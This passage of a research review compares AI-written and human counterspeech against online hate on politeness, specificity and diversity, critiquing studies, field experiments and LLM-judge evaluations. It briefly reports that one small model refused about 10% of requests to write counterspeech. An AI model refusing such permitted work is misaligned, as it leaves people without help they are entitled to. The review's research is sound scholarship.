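The specificity ratings measure how closely a reply addresses the post it answers. Song and colleagues conclude that AI replies are less specific than human ones, but their figures support this only for the comparison with Reddit users. Crowd workers' replies had a median rating of 2.5, below the rating of about 3 for AI replies from the plain prompt. The constrained replies were the most polite and the least specific, which suggests that training for civility can push a model towards replies that would suit any post.

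The paper lists recurring phrases. Prompted replies used "It's understandable that" and "By working together to address these issues", and often ended by encouraging constructive conversation. Constrained replies urged the poster to "strive for inclusivity, empathy, and respect for all people". Some replies objected to a single word and missed the point of the post, for example by explaining that a slur refers to people with mental disabilities when the poster was not talking about them.

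The same pattern appears in models from other developers. Martone and colleagues found phrases like "it's important to recognize" in their own drafts from GPT-4o mini, and they note that earlier studies found such phrases in counterspeech from Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Song and colleagues support their claim of uniformity with examples. They did not calculate a diversity score or count how often each phrase occurred. Examples can show that the model uses stock phrases, but not that it repeats itself more than people do, and they also found templates in the crowd workers' replies. The dataset is public, so other researchers could calculate diversity scores for users, crowd workers and all four methods.

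### Users, crowd workers and experts

The contrast between Reddit users and crowd workers complicates every comparison of humans with models, because groups of people also differ from one another. In *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*, Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) compared 3,847 expert replies from CONAN with 367 replies by Twitter users. They rated fairness from 1 to 3, where 3 means a respectful reply with no swearing and no attack on the poster. The experts averaged 2.95 and the Twitter users 2.35.

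That difference covers 30% of the scale, ten times the share that separates models from people in Song and colleagues' classifier scores. The comparison is rough because the scales and scoring methods differ. The experts also answered anti-Muslim messages composed for the dataset, while the Twitter users answered real tweets. Still, the comparison suggests that the choice of human group can matter more than whether the writer is a person or a model. The experts were also clearer (2.72 against 1.96), gave more evidence (1.47 against 1.07) and used emotional language in fewer of their replies (29% against 45%).

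Even experts do not share one standard. In Martone and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini wrote drafts for fact-checkers and NGO staff, following each group's own guidelines. The fact-checkers changed 45% of the drafts written to their guidelines, and the NGO staff changed 73% of theirs.

The choice of human group affects diversity too. The scores for mean semantic distance that Lin and colleagues and Saha and colleagues publish fall in this order:

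| Replies | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|
| GPT models, plain prompt | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Crowd workers, Gab and Reddit posts | 0.72 to 0.73 |
| GPT models, strategy and five examples | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Crowd workers, CROWDCOUNTER | 0.85 |
| Twitter users | 0.90 |

The GPT models were less varied than every human group when given a plain prompt, but more varied than the crowd workers in the older collections when given five examples. A researcher who used those workers as the human standard could therefore report that prompting with examples made the models at least as varied as people.

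There are several reasons to be cautious about that ordering. The crowd workers answered hateful posts on Gab and Reddit, while the GPT models answered comments on news articles, and a wider range of topics leads to a wider range of replies. Saha and colleagues excluded posts that were little more than slurs from CROWDCOUNTER because they thought such posts discourage diversity and invite template replies. The figures may also come from different embedding models, which would make their cosine distances impossible to compare. Lin and colleagues appear to have copied the Gab and Reddit figures from Saha and colleagues, since the two papers' numbers match on every measure they share, and they don't name the embedding model behind their own scores.

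CROWDCOUNTER shows that paid writers can produce varied replies. Only 44 people wrote its 3,435 replies, about 78 each, but the platform assigned them different types of reply and rejected near-copies of common ones. Under these rules, their replies were almost as varied as those of the Twitter users, who had no instructions.

Models can also produce uniform replies because the human replies they learn from are uniform. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned four models on about 2,000 pairs from each of the three crowd-written collections. The models' average diversity was 0.66 after training on the Gab replies, 0.64 on the Reddit replies and 0.81 on CROWDCOUNTER. These averages are 10%, 11% and 5% below the scores of the human replies in the same collections, whereas GPT-4 scored 31% below Twitter users. The models were small and old, and one, DialoGPT, derives from GPT-2. But Flan-T5 matched CROWDCOUNTER's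 human score of 0.85, so a model's replies can be as varied as the human replies it learned from.

### A Persian collection with trained writers

*ParsCN* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) describes 1,100 pairs of hateful messages and replies in Persian, and is a partial counterexample to the claim that models are more polite and less varied than human writers. Three native speakers, all with research experience in hate speech or counterspeech, wrote 450 of the replies. Another 150 are translations from MultiTarget-CONAN, an English collection that NGO experts produced with help from GPT-2. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B wrote 125 each of the remaining 500.

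The human writers worked from guidelines for respectful, empathetic replies with credible information, adapted from two campaigning organisations, PEN America and Get The Trolls Out. Developers train assistants to show the same courtesy. The writers also tried to vary their strategies and to avoid relying too much on denunciation.

The models in turn got help in sounding human from prompts that included human replies to similar messages as examples and suggested mixing two strategies. The prompts also called for fewer than 50 words, which removes much of the usual difference in length. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), for example, NGO replies averaged 24.8 words, while models from three developers wrote between 77 and 80 words when told to act as NGO workers.

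The table gives the scores for each source. Distinct-1 is the same measure as distinct-2, but for single words. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for a language model to predict, so a higher value means less predictable writing. Two raters scored tone from 1 to 5 for how respectful, empathetic and appropriate it was.

| Source | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Perplexity | Tone | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
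| Human writers | 0.384 | 0.879 | 158.45 | 4.79 | 0.061 |
| GPT-4o | 0.410 | 0.873 | 99.60 | 4.69 | 0.088 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.317 | 0.782 | 49.37 | 4.67 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.302 | 0.740 | 61.70 | 4.74 | 0.078 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.303 | 0.754 | 39.15 | 4.56 | 0.037 |
| Translated MultiTarget-CONAN | 0.405 | 0.892 | 100.42 | 4.51 | 0.106 |

The models were no more polite than people. People received the highest average rating for tone, although the differences were small and one of the two raters scored Qwen3 slightly higher. People's replies scored higher on toxicity than those of Claude and Gemini, but lower than those of GPT-4o and Qwen3. People who try to be respectful can evidently be as polite as an assistant, so the gap on Twitter and Reddit may largely reflect what users there were trying to do.

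The evidence on variety is mixed. GPT-4o's distinct-1 is higher than the human score and its distinct-2 is almost the same, while the other three models are clearly lower on both. The human replies are the least predictable by a wide margin, as measured by perplexity. But perplexity doesn't measure variety, and the translated replies score about the same as GPT-4o's, so low perplexity is not unique to text from language models.

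GPT-4o's lead on distinct-1 may come from the size of the samples. Scores near 0.4 must come from pooling many replies, because a single reply of about 26 words (the collection's average) repeats few words and would score much higher. Pooled scores fall as the pool grows. If Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity pooled all 450 human replies but only 125 from each model, the human score is too low for a fair comparison. The paper does not mention equalising the samples. If vocabulary grows with roughly the 0.7 power of a text's length, a common rule of thumb, a human score of 0.384 for 450 replies would correspond to about 0.56 for 125, well above GPT-4o's 0.410.

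Annotators reviewed all 500 model replies and corrected some of them. They made generic appeals to kindness or peace more specific and softened sarcastic or confrontational replies. The paper does not state whether the scores describe the replies before or after editing. If they describe the edited versions, the scores for variety and tone partly reflect the annotators' changes.

The study does not measure semantic diversity across replies. GPT-4o could use as many different words as the human writers and still make the same few points. ParsCN is therefore better evidence against a general politeness gap than against uniformity.

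### Which models these comparisons cover

The comparisons with human replies described so far cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 and Llama 3. ParsCN adds the somewhat newer GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3. These four came out between May 2024 and April 2025 and are well behind the assistants of late 2026.

*Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models* (Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie, 2026), although published in 2026, tested six small models from 2024, with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. Average diversity rose from 0.651 with no examples to 0.704 with one and 0.748 with twenty, much like the improvement that Lin and colleagues found. Toxicity also rose, from 0.046 to 0.075. The study supports the finding that examples increase diversity, but it gives no diversity score for human replies, so it can't show how much examples narrow the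 gap between models and humans.

It also shows why a high diversity score can mislead. The smallest model, SmolLM 135M, had the highest score, 0.772, but human raters called 14% of its replies to prompts with one example gibberish and another 18% irrelevant. Llama 3.2 1B refused about 10% of requests, often in similar words, and Muhammad and colleagues suggest that this is why the Llama models scored lowest for diversity. The score doesn't distinguish safety refusals from stock appeals for respect, though they are different problems.

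Research on other kinds of writing does not support a simple prediction about newer models. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) found that the vocabulary patterns of GPT-4.5 and o4-mini were further from those of humans than the patterns of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were. This does not necessarily mean the newer models' vocabulary was less varied. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models replying on social media used a more varied vocabulary than human tweets did when the samples were small, and examples brought them closer to the human level. A newer model might therefore use a wider variety of words than people do without expressing a wider variety of meanings.

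Researchers already use newer models to write counterspeech. In *Echoes of Norms* (2026), a study of how counterspeech bots influence bystanders, GPT-5 wrote the replies using eight set strategies. Replies from models at that level may or may not still be more polite and more alike than human ones. A good test would have users, crowd workers and experts answer the same posts as the model, at similar length, and would score equal numbers of unedited replies from the model and each human group.

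## Reader ratings and field experiments: do politeness and sameness matter?

Readers tend to rate model-written comments above human ones, but high ratings don't mean the replies work. In a field experiment on Twitter/X, a model's replies did not measurably reduce hateful posting and may have made some users more hostile. The effect of sameness is harder to judge because none of the studies discussed here varied how many similar replies a reader saw.

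### Which comments readers find constructive

Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, ran experiments with about 600 crowd workers in India and the United States. The workers read Reddit threads that contained Islamophobic or homophobic comments, then wrote or judged comments meant to be constructive. Not all of these comments were counterspeech, because participants wrote from their own point of view and half of GPT-4's comments took the critical side, including one that called on "Islamic society" to reform.

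The researchers first had GPT-4 write comments in two styles. "Logical" comments took a side and backed it with claims and examples, while "dialectical" ones acknowledged opposing views and looked for middle ground. When people compared two comments, they judged the dialectical one more constructive 68% of the time. GPT-4 did so 84% of the time.

People and GPT-4 also gave different reasons for their choices. Politeness made up 24% of GPT-4's reasons and balance between viewpoints 25%, compared with 18% each for people. People most often cited solutions (23%) and logic and facts (21%), and gave logic and facts more weight than GPT-4 did. The overall difference is statistically significant but small (effect size phi = 0.13, where the maximum is 1).

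Another group of workers then wrote comments of at least 50 words, either alone or with GPT-4 revising their drafts. When 157 new participants compared pairs of comments, they preferred GPT-4's own comments to human ones in 74% of 141 pairs, and co-written comments to human ones in 64% of 401 pairs. They had no significant preference between GPT-4's comments and co-written ones. Americans preferred GPT-4's comments to human ones more often (81%) than Indians did (69%).

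The paper states that readers were 8.51 times more likely to choose GPT-4's comment than the human one, and 3.19 times more likely to choose the co-written one. These figures are too high because the calculation counts every pair twice, which squares the odds. Without the double counting, the odds are about 2.9 to 1 and 1.8 to 1, which still show a clear preference for both over the human comment.

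It is less clear that politeness caused these results. GPT-4's comments were longer than the human ones and contained more wording that signals an argument, such as "therefore" and "due to". The paper does not list politeness markers among the significant differences. GPT-4 may therefore have won partly because its comments gave the reasoning that people value, or simply because they were longer. The judges were bystanders, not the people whose views the comments challenged. The same was true in Lin and colleagues' test, where 77.4% of workers found GPT-4's reply more convincing.

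### How revising with a model changes a comment

In 87 of the 102 co-written comments, the writer used at least part of GPT-4's suggestion. The tone of these comments changed considerably between the first draft and the final version.

| Average | First draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1, higher is more positive) | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Politeness markers per comment | 9.86 | 12.44 |
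| Words | 49 | 73 |

The rise in politeness markers is misleading because the comments also got longer. The rate fell from about 20 markers per 100 words in the drafts to 17 in the final versions. The fall in toxicity is better evidence of a milder tone.

GPT-4's milder version sometimes changed the writer's meaning. One Indian participant supported legal protection for LGBTQ people but opposed same-sex marriage, which GPT-4's revision endorsed. Another called Muslims "hardcore", which GPT-4 changed to "deep-seated religious commitment". When people edited a suggestion before using it, they made it less positive and slightly more toxic, though that comparison covered only ten edits.

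Shahid and colleagues also tested whether using the same model made people's comments more alike. Among comments on the same thread by people with the same stance, average semantic similarity was 0.42 for those co-written with the model and 0.41 for those people wrote alone, which was not a significant difference. This is a form of per-input diversity, measured across many writers instead of many outputs from one model. Each writer had to produce at least 20 words before asking for help, so the variety probably came from the drafts. The researchers did not report the same measure for comments that GPT-4 wrote by itself.

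The paper also reports a higher distinct-2 for co-written comments (0.99 versus 0.97), but it appears to calculate the score separately for each comment. If so, a high score means that a comment rarely repeats its own word pairs, and it could still be nearly identical to other comments.

### A field experiment on Twitter/X

Ratings cannot show whether a reply changes the behaviour of the person who receives it. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested this with users who had posted hateful content on Twitter/X in June and July 2024. They assigned the users at random to five groups:

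- **Control:** no reply.
- **Generic empathy:** one of five prewritten messages that asked the user to think of other people's feelings.
- **Generic warning:** one of five prewritten messages about the risks to the user's job, reputation or relationships.
- **Tailored empathy:** an empathetic reply that Llama 3 70B wrote for the particular post.
- **Tailored warning:** a warning that Llama 3 70B wrote for the particular post.

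Each user outside the control group received one public reply from a researcher-run account with an ordinary English name. The analysis covers 2,664 users. Over the next two weeks, the researchers recorded whether users deleted the original post, how many hateful posts they made and how the toxicity of their posts changed.

| Group | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
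|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour and account details, the researchers found that only the generic warning significantly improved on the control group, which received nothing. Users who received this warning made 1.03 fewer hateful posts (p = 0.022). Those who received tailored empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post than the control group (p = 0.035). Generic empathy had a similar effect that narrowly missed significance.

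The claim that tailoring can backfire rests on two direct comparisons with the generic messages. Users made 0.84 more hateful posts after a tailored warning than after a generic one (p = 0.032), and toxicity rose by 2.80 percentage points more after tailored empathy than after generic empathy (p = 0.048). The other four comparisons showed no significant difference.

This is weak evidence of harm, and it is safer to conclude that tailoring brought no detectable benefit. The paper describes no correction for six comparisons, and neither result would pass a standard one, which would require p below about 0.008. The result for warnings was also no longer significant (p = 0.107) when the researchers allowed the effect to differ between paying subscribers and other users. The reduction in hateful posts after generic warnings would fail a similar correction.

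The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of tailoring, because the tailored and generic messages differed in other ways. A model wrote the tailored replies and people wrote the generic ones, so users may have reacted to machine-sounding text. The tailored replies were also more accusatory. They tended to name the offending word and explain why it was harmful, whereas a typical generic warning opens with "Be mindful of what you post online". To separate these causes, researchers would also need to test tailored replies written by people and generic ones written by a model.

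The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of politeness, since all four kinds of reply were civil. But a kinder strategy may not always be better, because users deleted fewer posts after either kind of empathetic reply than after no reply. Hangartner and colleagues, whose messages inspired the generic ones here, found in an earlier field experiment that empathy reduced racist posts on the same platform. Bär and colleagues suggest that Twitter/X has since become more hostile.

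### Which kinds of context help

The tailored replies on Twitter/X drew only on the hateful post. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2025) tested richer context by having 36 versions of Llama 2 13B reply to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Some versions saw earlier messages in the conversation, and some saw ten of the user's past comments or a summary of the user's style and interests. The researchers also fine-tuned many versions on counterspeech, Reddit exchanges or both. Crowd workers then rated sample replies from seven versions.

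This study first appeared in December 2024. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, from July 2026, reports the same experiment at greater length. It uses the same 128 comments and the same ratings, from 2,444 workers who saw only the comment and the reply and 2,353 who also saw the context. The later paper adds useful analysis but is not a replication, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

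Workers who did not see the context gave the best ratings to the version that used both the conversation and the user's past comments. They judged its replies more adequate than the plain model's and more likely to persuade the author of the toxic comment. Among workers who did see the context, the version that used only the conversation had a significant advantage in persuading the author. Conversation history helped in both settings, but the value of a user's past comments is less certain. Length may also have affected the ratings, since the plain model's replies averaged 56 tokens and those from the version with both kinds of context averaged 74.

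Fine-tuned versions did worse than the plain model on nearly everything except sounding human. They did better on automatic scores, including those for diversity.

| Version | Diversity | No moderating language | Too short, cut off or copied | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.56 | 0% | 1% | 56 |
| With conversation | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| With conversation and past comments | 0.62 | 0% | 1% | 74 |
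| Four fine-tuned versions | 0.77 to 0.85 | 36% to 91% | 20% to 41% | 12 to 19 |

Cima and colleagues ranked the seven versions by combining diversity with other automatic scores, such as relevance, readability and toxicity. They compared this ranking with the workers' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was −0.05 for workers who did not see the context and −0.43 for those who did. The two groups of workers agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.62. These figures are rough because there were only seven versions, but the automatic ranking clearly predicted readers' preferences poorly.

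One reason is that broken or copied replies can also score as diverse, like the gibberish in Muhammad and colleagues' study. The "no moderating language" column counts replies that neither appeal to norms nor tell the poster to do anything, so a factual rebuttal can fall into it and still be good counterspeech. Readers may have rated such replies lower because they expected something that sounded like a moderator.

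The 2026 paper also used software to identify the main emotion in each of the 140 replies that workers rated. Angry replies scored significantly lower for persuasiveness, which supports using a civil tone. But joyful replies also scored fairly low, and replies that conveyed trust or anticipation scored highest. Readers seem to prefer a measured reply to a very cheerful one.

### What people who write counterspeech want

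*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (Schmidt and Koch, 2026) summarises a 2024 study of counterspeakers by Jimin Mun and colleagues. Participants wanted help with wording, facts and managing their own emotions, but not necessarily with being polite. They also worried that using AI would make their replies less authentic and weaken their sense of agency and responsibility.

Schmidt and Koch built a browser tool to address these concerns. Users must enter their own ideas before Llama 3.3 70B generates three suggestions, which they can edit. Ten people replied to three hateful messages twice, first without the tool and then with it. Three of them had occasionally written counterspeech before.

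Participants rated each assisted reply on whether it reflected who they were, whether they felt agency over it and accountability for it, whether it sounded natural and whether they would post it. Most ratings were favourable, with naturalness the lowest. Participants did not rate agency for unassisted replies, so the study cannot show whether the tool weakened their sense of agency. Four participants were more willing to post assisted replies than unassisted ones, two were less willing and four were equally willing.

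Other participants rated the quality of the replies from 1 to 5. Average empathy rose from 3.11 without the tool to 3.98 with it, persuasiveness from 3.29 to 3.60 and specificity from 3.69 to 3.90. These gains are hard to interpret because everyone used the tool on their second attempt, after practising on the same messages. The raters also agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.31.

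Participants took longer to reply with the tool, averaging 3.88 minutes per reply compared with 2.52 without it, even though they already knew the messages. In the constructiveness experiment, GPT-4's help made people faster: those who had it took 5.17 minutes and those without it took 6.71. That experiment required everyone to write at least 50 words, which may have made a model's help more useful.

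Humour particularly frustrated participants, who often found that the tool ignored requests for sarcasm or wit. All five interviewees wanted a wider range of styles, and one disliked "textbook phrases" such as "I understand where you're coming from". Some participants from the groups under attack felt that empathy towards the attacker was false or dismissive of their anger, though one welcomed help with being nicer.

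The tool's design contributed to this. Its instructions to the model gave empathy priority over the user's own wishes, and its interface had no setting for humour or any other strategy. But the complaint also arose without this tool, in the constructiveness experiment, where participants objected to GPT-4's "HR-sounding language" and one asked it to be passive-aggressive.

### How far to trust a language model as judge

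Collecting human ratings is slow and exposes the raters to abuse, so some researchers ask a language model to score counterspeech instead. If the scoring model favours polite text, it will inflate the scores of models that write politely. This is a realistic concern because GPT-4 gave more weight to politeness and balance than people did in the constructiveness experiment. But GPT-4 wrote all the comments in that part of the experiment, so the result does not show that it would prefer a model's comment to a person's.

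Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, compared 12 judge models with human experts on 1,400 replies. The judges scored each reply for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use without editing. The best combination of model, prompt and quality reached a kappa of only 0.19 for agreement with the experts, not far above chance. Four of the models gave every reply the lowest score under almost every prompt.

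Judges did somewhat better at ranking replies than at matching the experts' exact scores. The best rank correlation was 0.43 for aggressiveness, the quality closest to politeness. For suitability it was only 0.05, so the judges could barely tell which replies the experts would have used without editing.

Model judges can also agree with each other without being accurate. When two of the models, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, chose the more coherent of two replies, their kappa with each other was 0.76, but OLMo's kappa with the experts on the same task was 0.21. A researcher who used several models to check one another could mistake a shared bias for a reliable result.

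These results may understate how well current LLM judges perform. The study excluded proprietary models, and the open models it tested are well behind those of late 2026. It also had them score replies without reasoning first. The experts gave 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, and such a narrow spread makes high agreement harder to reach.

People wrote all 1,400 replies, so the study cannot measure whether language-model judges favour model-written text. Testing for that bias would require experts and language-model judges to score human and model replies of similar quality. The bias would not affect the main politeness comparisons described earlier, by Lin and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, because they relied on human raters and specialised classifiers.

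### What is known about repetition

The contextualised counterspeech study comes closest to testing how readers respond to sameness. Readers rated replies from the versions without fine-tuning higher than those from the fine-tuned versions, even though they were the most formulaic and more similar to one another. 90% of them contained at least one stock moderation phrase, and their average similarity was 0.38, against 0.21 for the fine-tuned versions.

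That does not mean readers liked the repetition, since so many of the more varied replies were defective. But each worker rated 14 replies, so most had a chance to notice recurring phrases. The replies appeared in random order, so the researchers could use the existing data to check whether workers rated formulaic replies lower as they saw more of them, but neither paper reports such a test.

The Twitter/X experiment shows only that generic wording does not obviously make a message less effective when a person sees it once. Roughly 100 users received each stock message, but each user received only one. Bär and colleagues wrote five versions of each type of message because they expected strong repetition to irritate people, but they did not test this assumption.

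Tests that compare pairs of replies, like Lin and colleagues' persuasion test, cannot measure the effect of repetition either. Raters generally prefer familiar text, so they could even favour a stock phrase that they see only once. The complaints about "textbook phrases" came from people using a writing tool, who saw several suggestions for every message. These complaints suggest that repetition can become irritating, but people choosing words to post under their own name may be more sensitive to it than people scrolling past.

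Shahid and colleagues cite earlier research in which overwhelming agreement in a thread discouraged people from joining in. But people can agree with each other in very different words. To measure the effect of repetition itself, researchers would have to show some readers a thread of near-identical replies and others a thread of varied ones, with tone, length and quality held equal.

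## Surveys of many models: how general uniform output is

Outside counterspeech, assistants from different developers also give similar answers when people ask for metaphors, story characters or product ideas. Surveys of these tasks cover more models than the counterspeech studies, including newer ones. Most of these surveys give each model the same request many times, which measures per-input diversity directly. As with counterspeech, groups of people give more varied answers than models do, but some of the best-known figures make models look more repetitive than they are.

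### Repetition on real requests

The broadest survey is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, according to Jiang's computer science school (Allen School, 2026). The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 models, using GPT-4o to remove those with a single right answer. They then had three people judge each of 100 requests, and at least two of the three considered 89 of them open-ended.

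The researchers sampled more than 70 models and based their main comparisons on 25, with 50 answers from each model to each test request. They set the temperature to 1 and sampled each token from the most likely ones that together hold 90% of the probability. They measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine distance used in the counterspeech studies. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

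Jiang and colleagues compared these numbers with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

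In the original survey, at least 61% of all same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share under the stricter reference point. So the repetition is real but smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The similarity between models is less certain, because the low end of its range, 0.71, is about what answers with different ideas would score. The stricter reference point comes from models' answers, so a writing style common to all models could raise it.

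Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight of the 25 models on average. All 50 would come from one model if the models' answers never overlapped, and from about 22 models, by Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate, if it made no difference which model had written an answer. Eight is between these two figures, so the models' answers overlap but remain distinguishable.

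Newer models still produce repetitive output. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

### The metaphor about time

In the survey's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time. The first version of the paper reported that the 1,250 answers formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The October 2026 revision calls the weaver cluster secondary.

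The clusters came from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, which leaves out most of the variation. Schaeffer and colleagues instead had a language model label what each answer compared time to. It labeled 2,150 answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, from 43 models with downloadable weights, and 750 new answers from Schaeffer and colleagues' own 15 models.

| Time compared to | Original survey's answers | New answers |
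|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The new answers look more varied partly because 132 of them offered several metaphors. Of the 617 that used only one, 85.1% used the river, so two of these answers picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time. The counts contradict the description of two clusters, but a single dominant metaphor means the answers are even less varied than two clusters would be.

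Time is also an unusually repetitive topic. Across all 12 topics, including love, food and the internet, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

People might favour the river too, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Neither paper has human answers to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowd workers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compares people's metaphors with those of simulated crowds, in which a model plays many different writers. In the first comparison, the strongest simulation, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the human pool's diversity. Raising the temperature increased diversity only up to a plateau.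 GPT-4o mini exceeded that plateau at a temperature of 2, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

### Where people's tastes differ

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements on answers to 50 of the requests, with 25 people judging each item. Of these, 18,750 are ratings of single answers on a scale of 1 to 5, and 12,500 are choices between two answers. The raters often disagreed about which answer was better.

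The researchers compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models prompted to act as judges. The scores tracked human ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally or disagreed about. This matters for training because a reward model that scores one of two equally good answers clearly higher will make an assistant more likely to give that answer.

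However, part of the drop would occur with any judge. When average ratings barely differ, the differences are largely chance, which no judge can predict. Answers that divide raters also tend to have middling averages, so their averages differ little too. A fairer benchmark would be how well half of the human raters predict the other half's averages on the same answers.

Tastes in counterspeech probably differ, since users of Schmidt and Koch's writing tool disagreed about empathy. A single quality score would hide that disagreement.

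### Character names

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, November 2026) covers 44,782 stories generated in four languages by 20 models, some of them variants of the same system. When models had no special instructions, their most common name went to 21% of their named characters on average, and their five most common names to 46%. In the English stories, 18% of the characters were called Elara. The most common name in the US birth records that the researchers used was Jacob, at 0.7%.

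The researchers then gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The table shows the effect on six models, each of which wrote about 200 stories per condition.

| Model | Top name before (uses) | Top name after (uses) | Chance that two characters share a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | Zorion (19) | 18.8% → 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | Zog (30) | 15.1% → 4.0% |
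| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Hemlock (44) | 9.1% → 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Mira (19) | Rowan (6) | 3.8% → 0.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | Veyra (42) | 3.2% → 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Abenteurer (4) | Zorvath (78) | 2.8% → 8.1% |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because suppressing one set of names makes another more common. On average, the new names were less concentrated than the old ones, although the paper says they "concentrate just as heavily". Excluding Llama, which rarely named its characters until it received the list, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from about 7.2% to 1.6%. The part due to previously uncommon names rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. The names also became stranger. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%.

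In a more effective method, the model wrote each story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, and software picked one set. This cut the chance of a shared name to 0.8%. When the software also kept a running count and rejected names that had become common, the chance fell to 0.4%, and the share of real names stayed closer to its original level. The models could evidently produce many other names, but often repeated the same ones when they wrote each story from scratch.

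### One author or a crowd

Lin and colleagues compared many Twitter users with models that can each be seen as a single author. Whether that comparison is fair depends on its purpose.

Comparing one model with many people is fair when judging a deployed system that answers everyone. If a platform posted one model's replies in place of replies from hundreds of people, its readers would see less variety. If the system would replace a small team, that team is the better baseline. For example, three people wrote the new human replies in ParsCN, and 44 wrote those in CROWDCOUNTER.

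The same comparison is an unfair test of how well a model can vary its writing, because one person would repeat themselves too. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) separate the two questions in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and gave GPT-4o the same task in 99 separate conversations. The people and the model both gave one idea at a time and could see their earlier ones. The researchers then had a model sort each idea by type of fitness, psychological need and product form, with 28 categories in all.

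| Measure | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| New categories per additional idea, within one person or conversation | 1.020 | 1.023 |
| Categories covered by ten first ideas, each from a different person or conversation | 14.3 | 8.7 |
| Different combinations of categories among all 990 ideas | 208 | 89 |

Within a single conversation, GPT-4o varied its ideas as much as one person did. Across conversations, it kept starting from the same few ideas, whereas different people started from different ones. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on this measure. Ten of its first ideas covered only 4.2 categories on average, and the minimum possible is three.

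A system that drafts each counterspeech reply in a fresh conversation would have the second problem. It has no record of its earlier replies, so it cannot avoid an argument it has already used 50 times, whereas a person would remember using it. Showing the model its earlier replies might reduce repetition, as the running count did for names, but the counterspeech comparisons did not test this.

Deng and colleagues also found that embeddings exaggerate the gap between people and models. The standardised difference in diversity between people and GPT-4o was two to three times as large when they measured it with embeddings instead of categories. The model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71 because it described both in the same terms. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were worded differently. The semantic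 diversity scores in the counterspeech studies also come from embeddings, so GPT-4's 31% shortfall against Twitter users may partly reflect uniform phrasing rather than uniform arguments.

### Whether several models would restore variety

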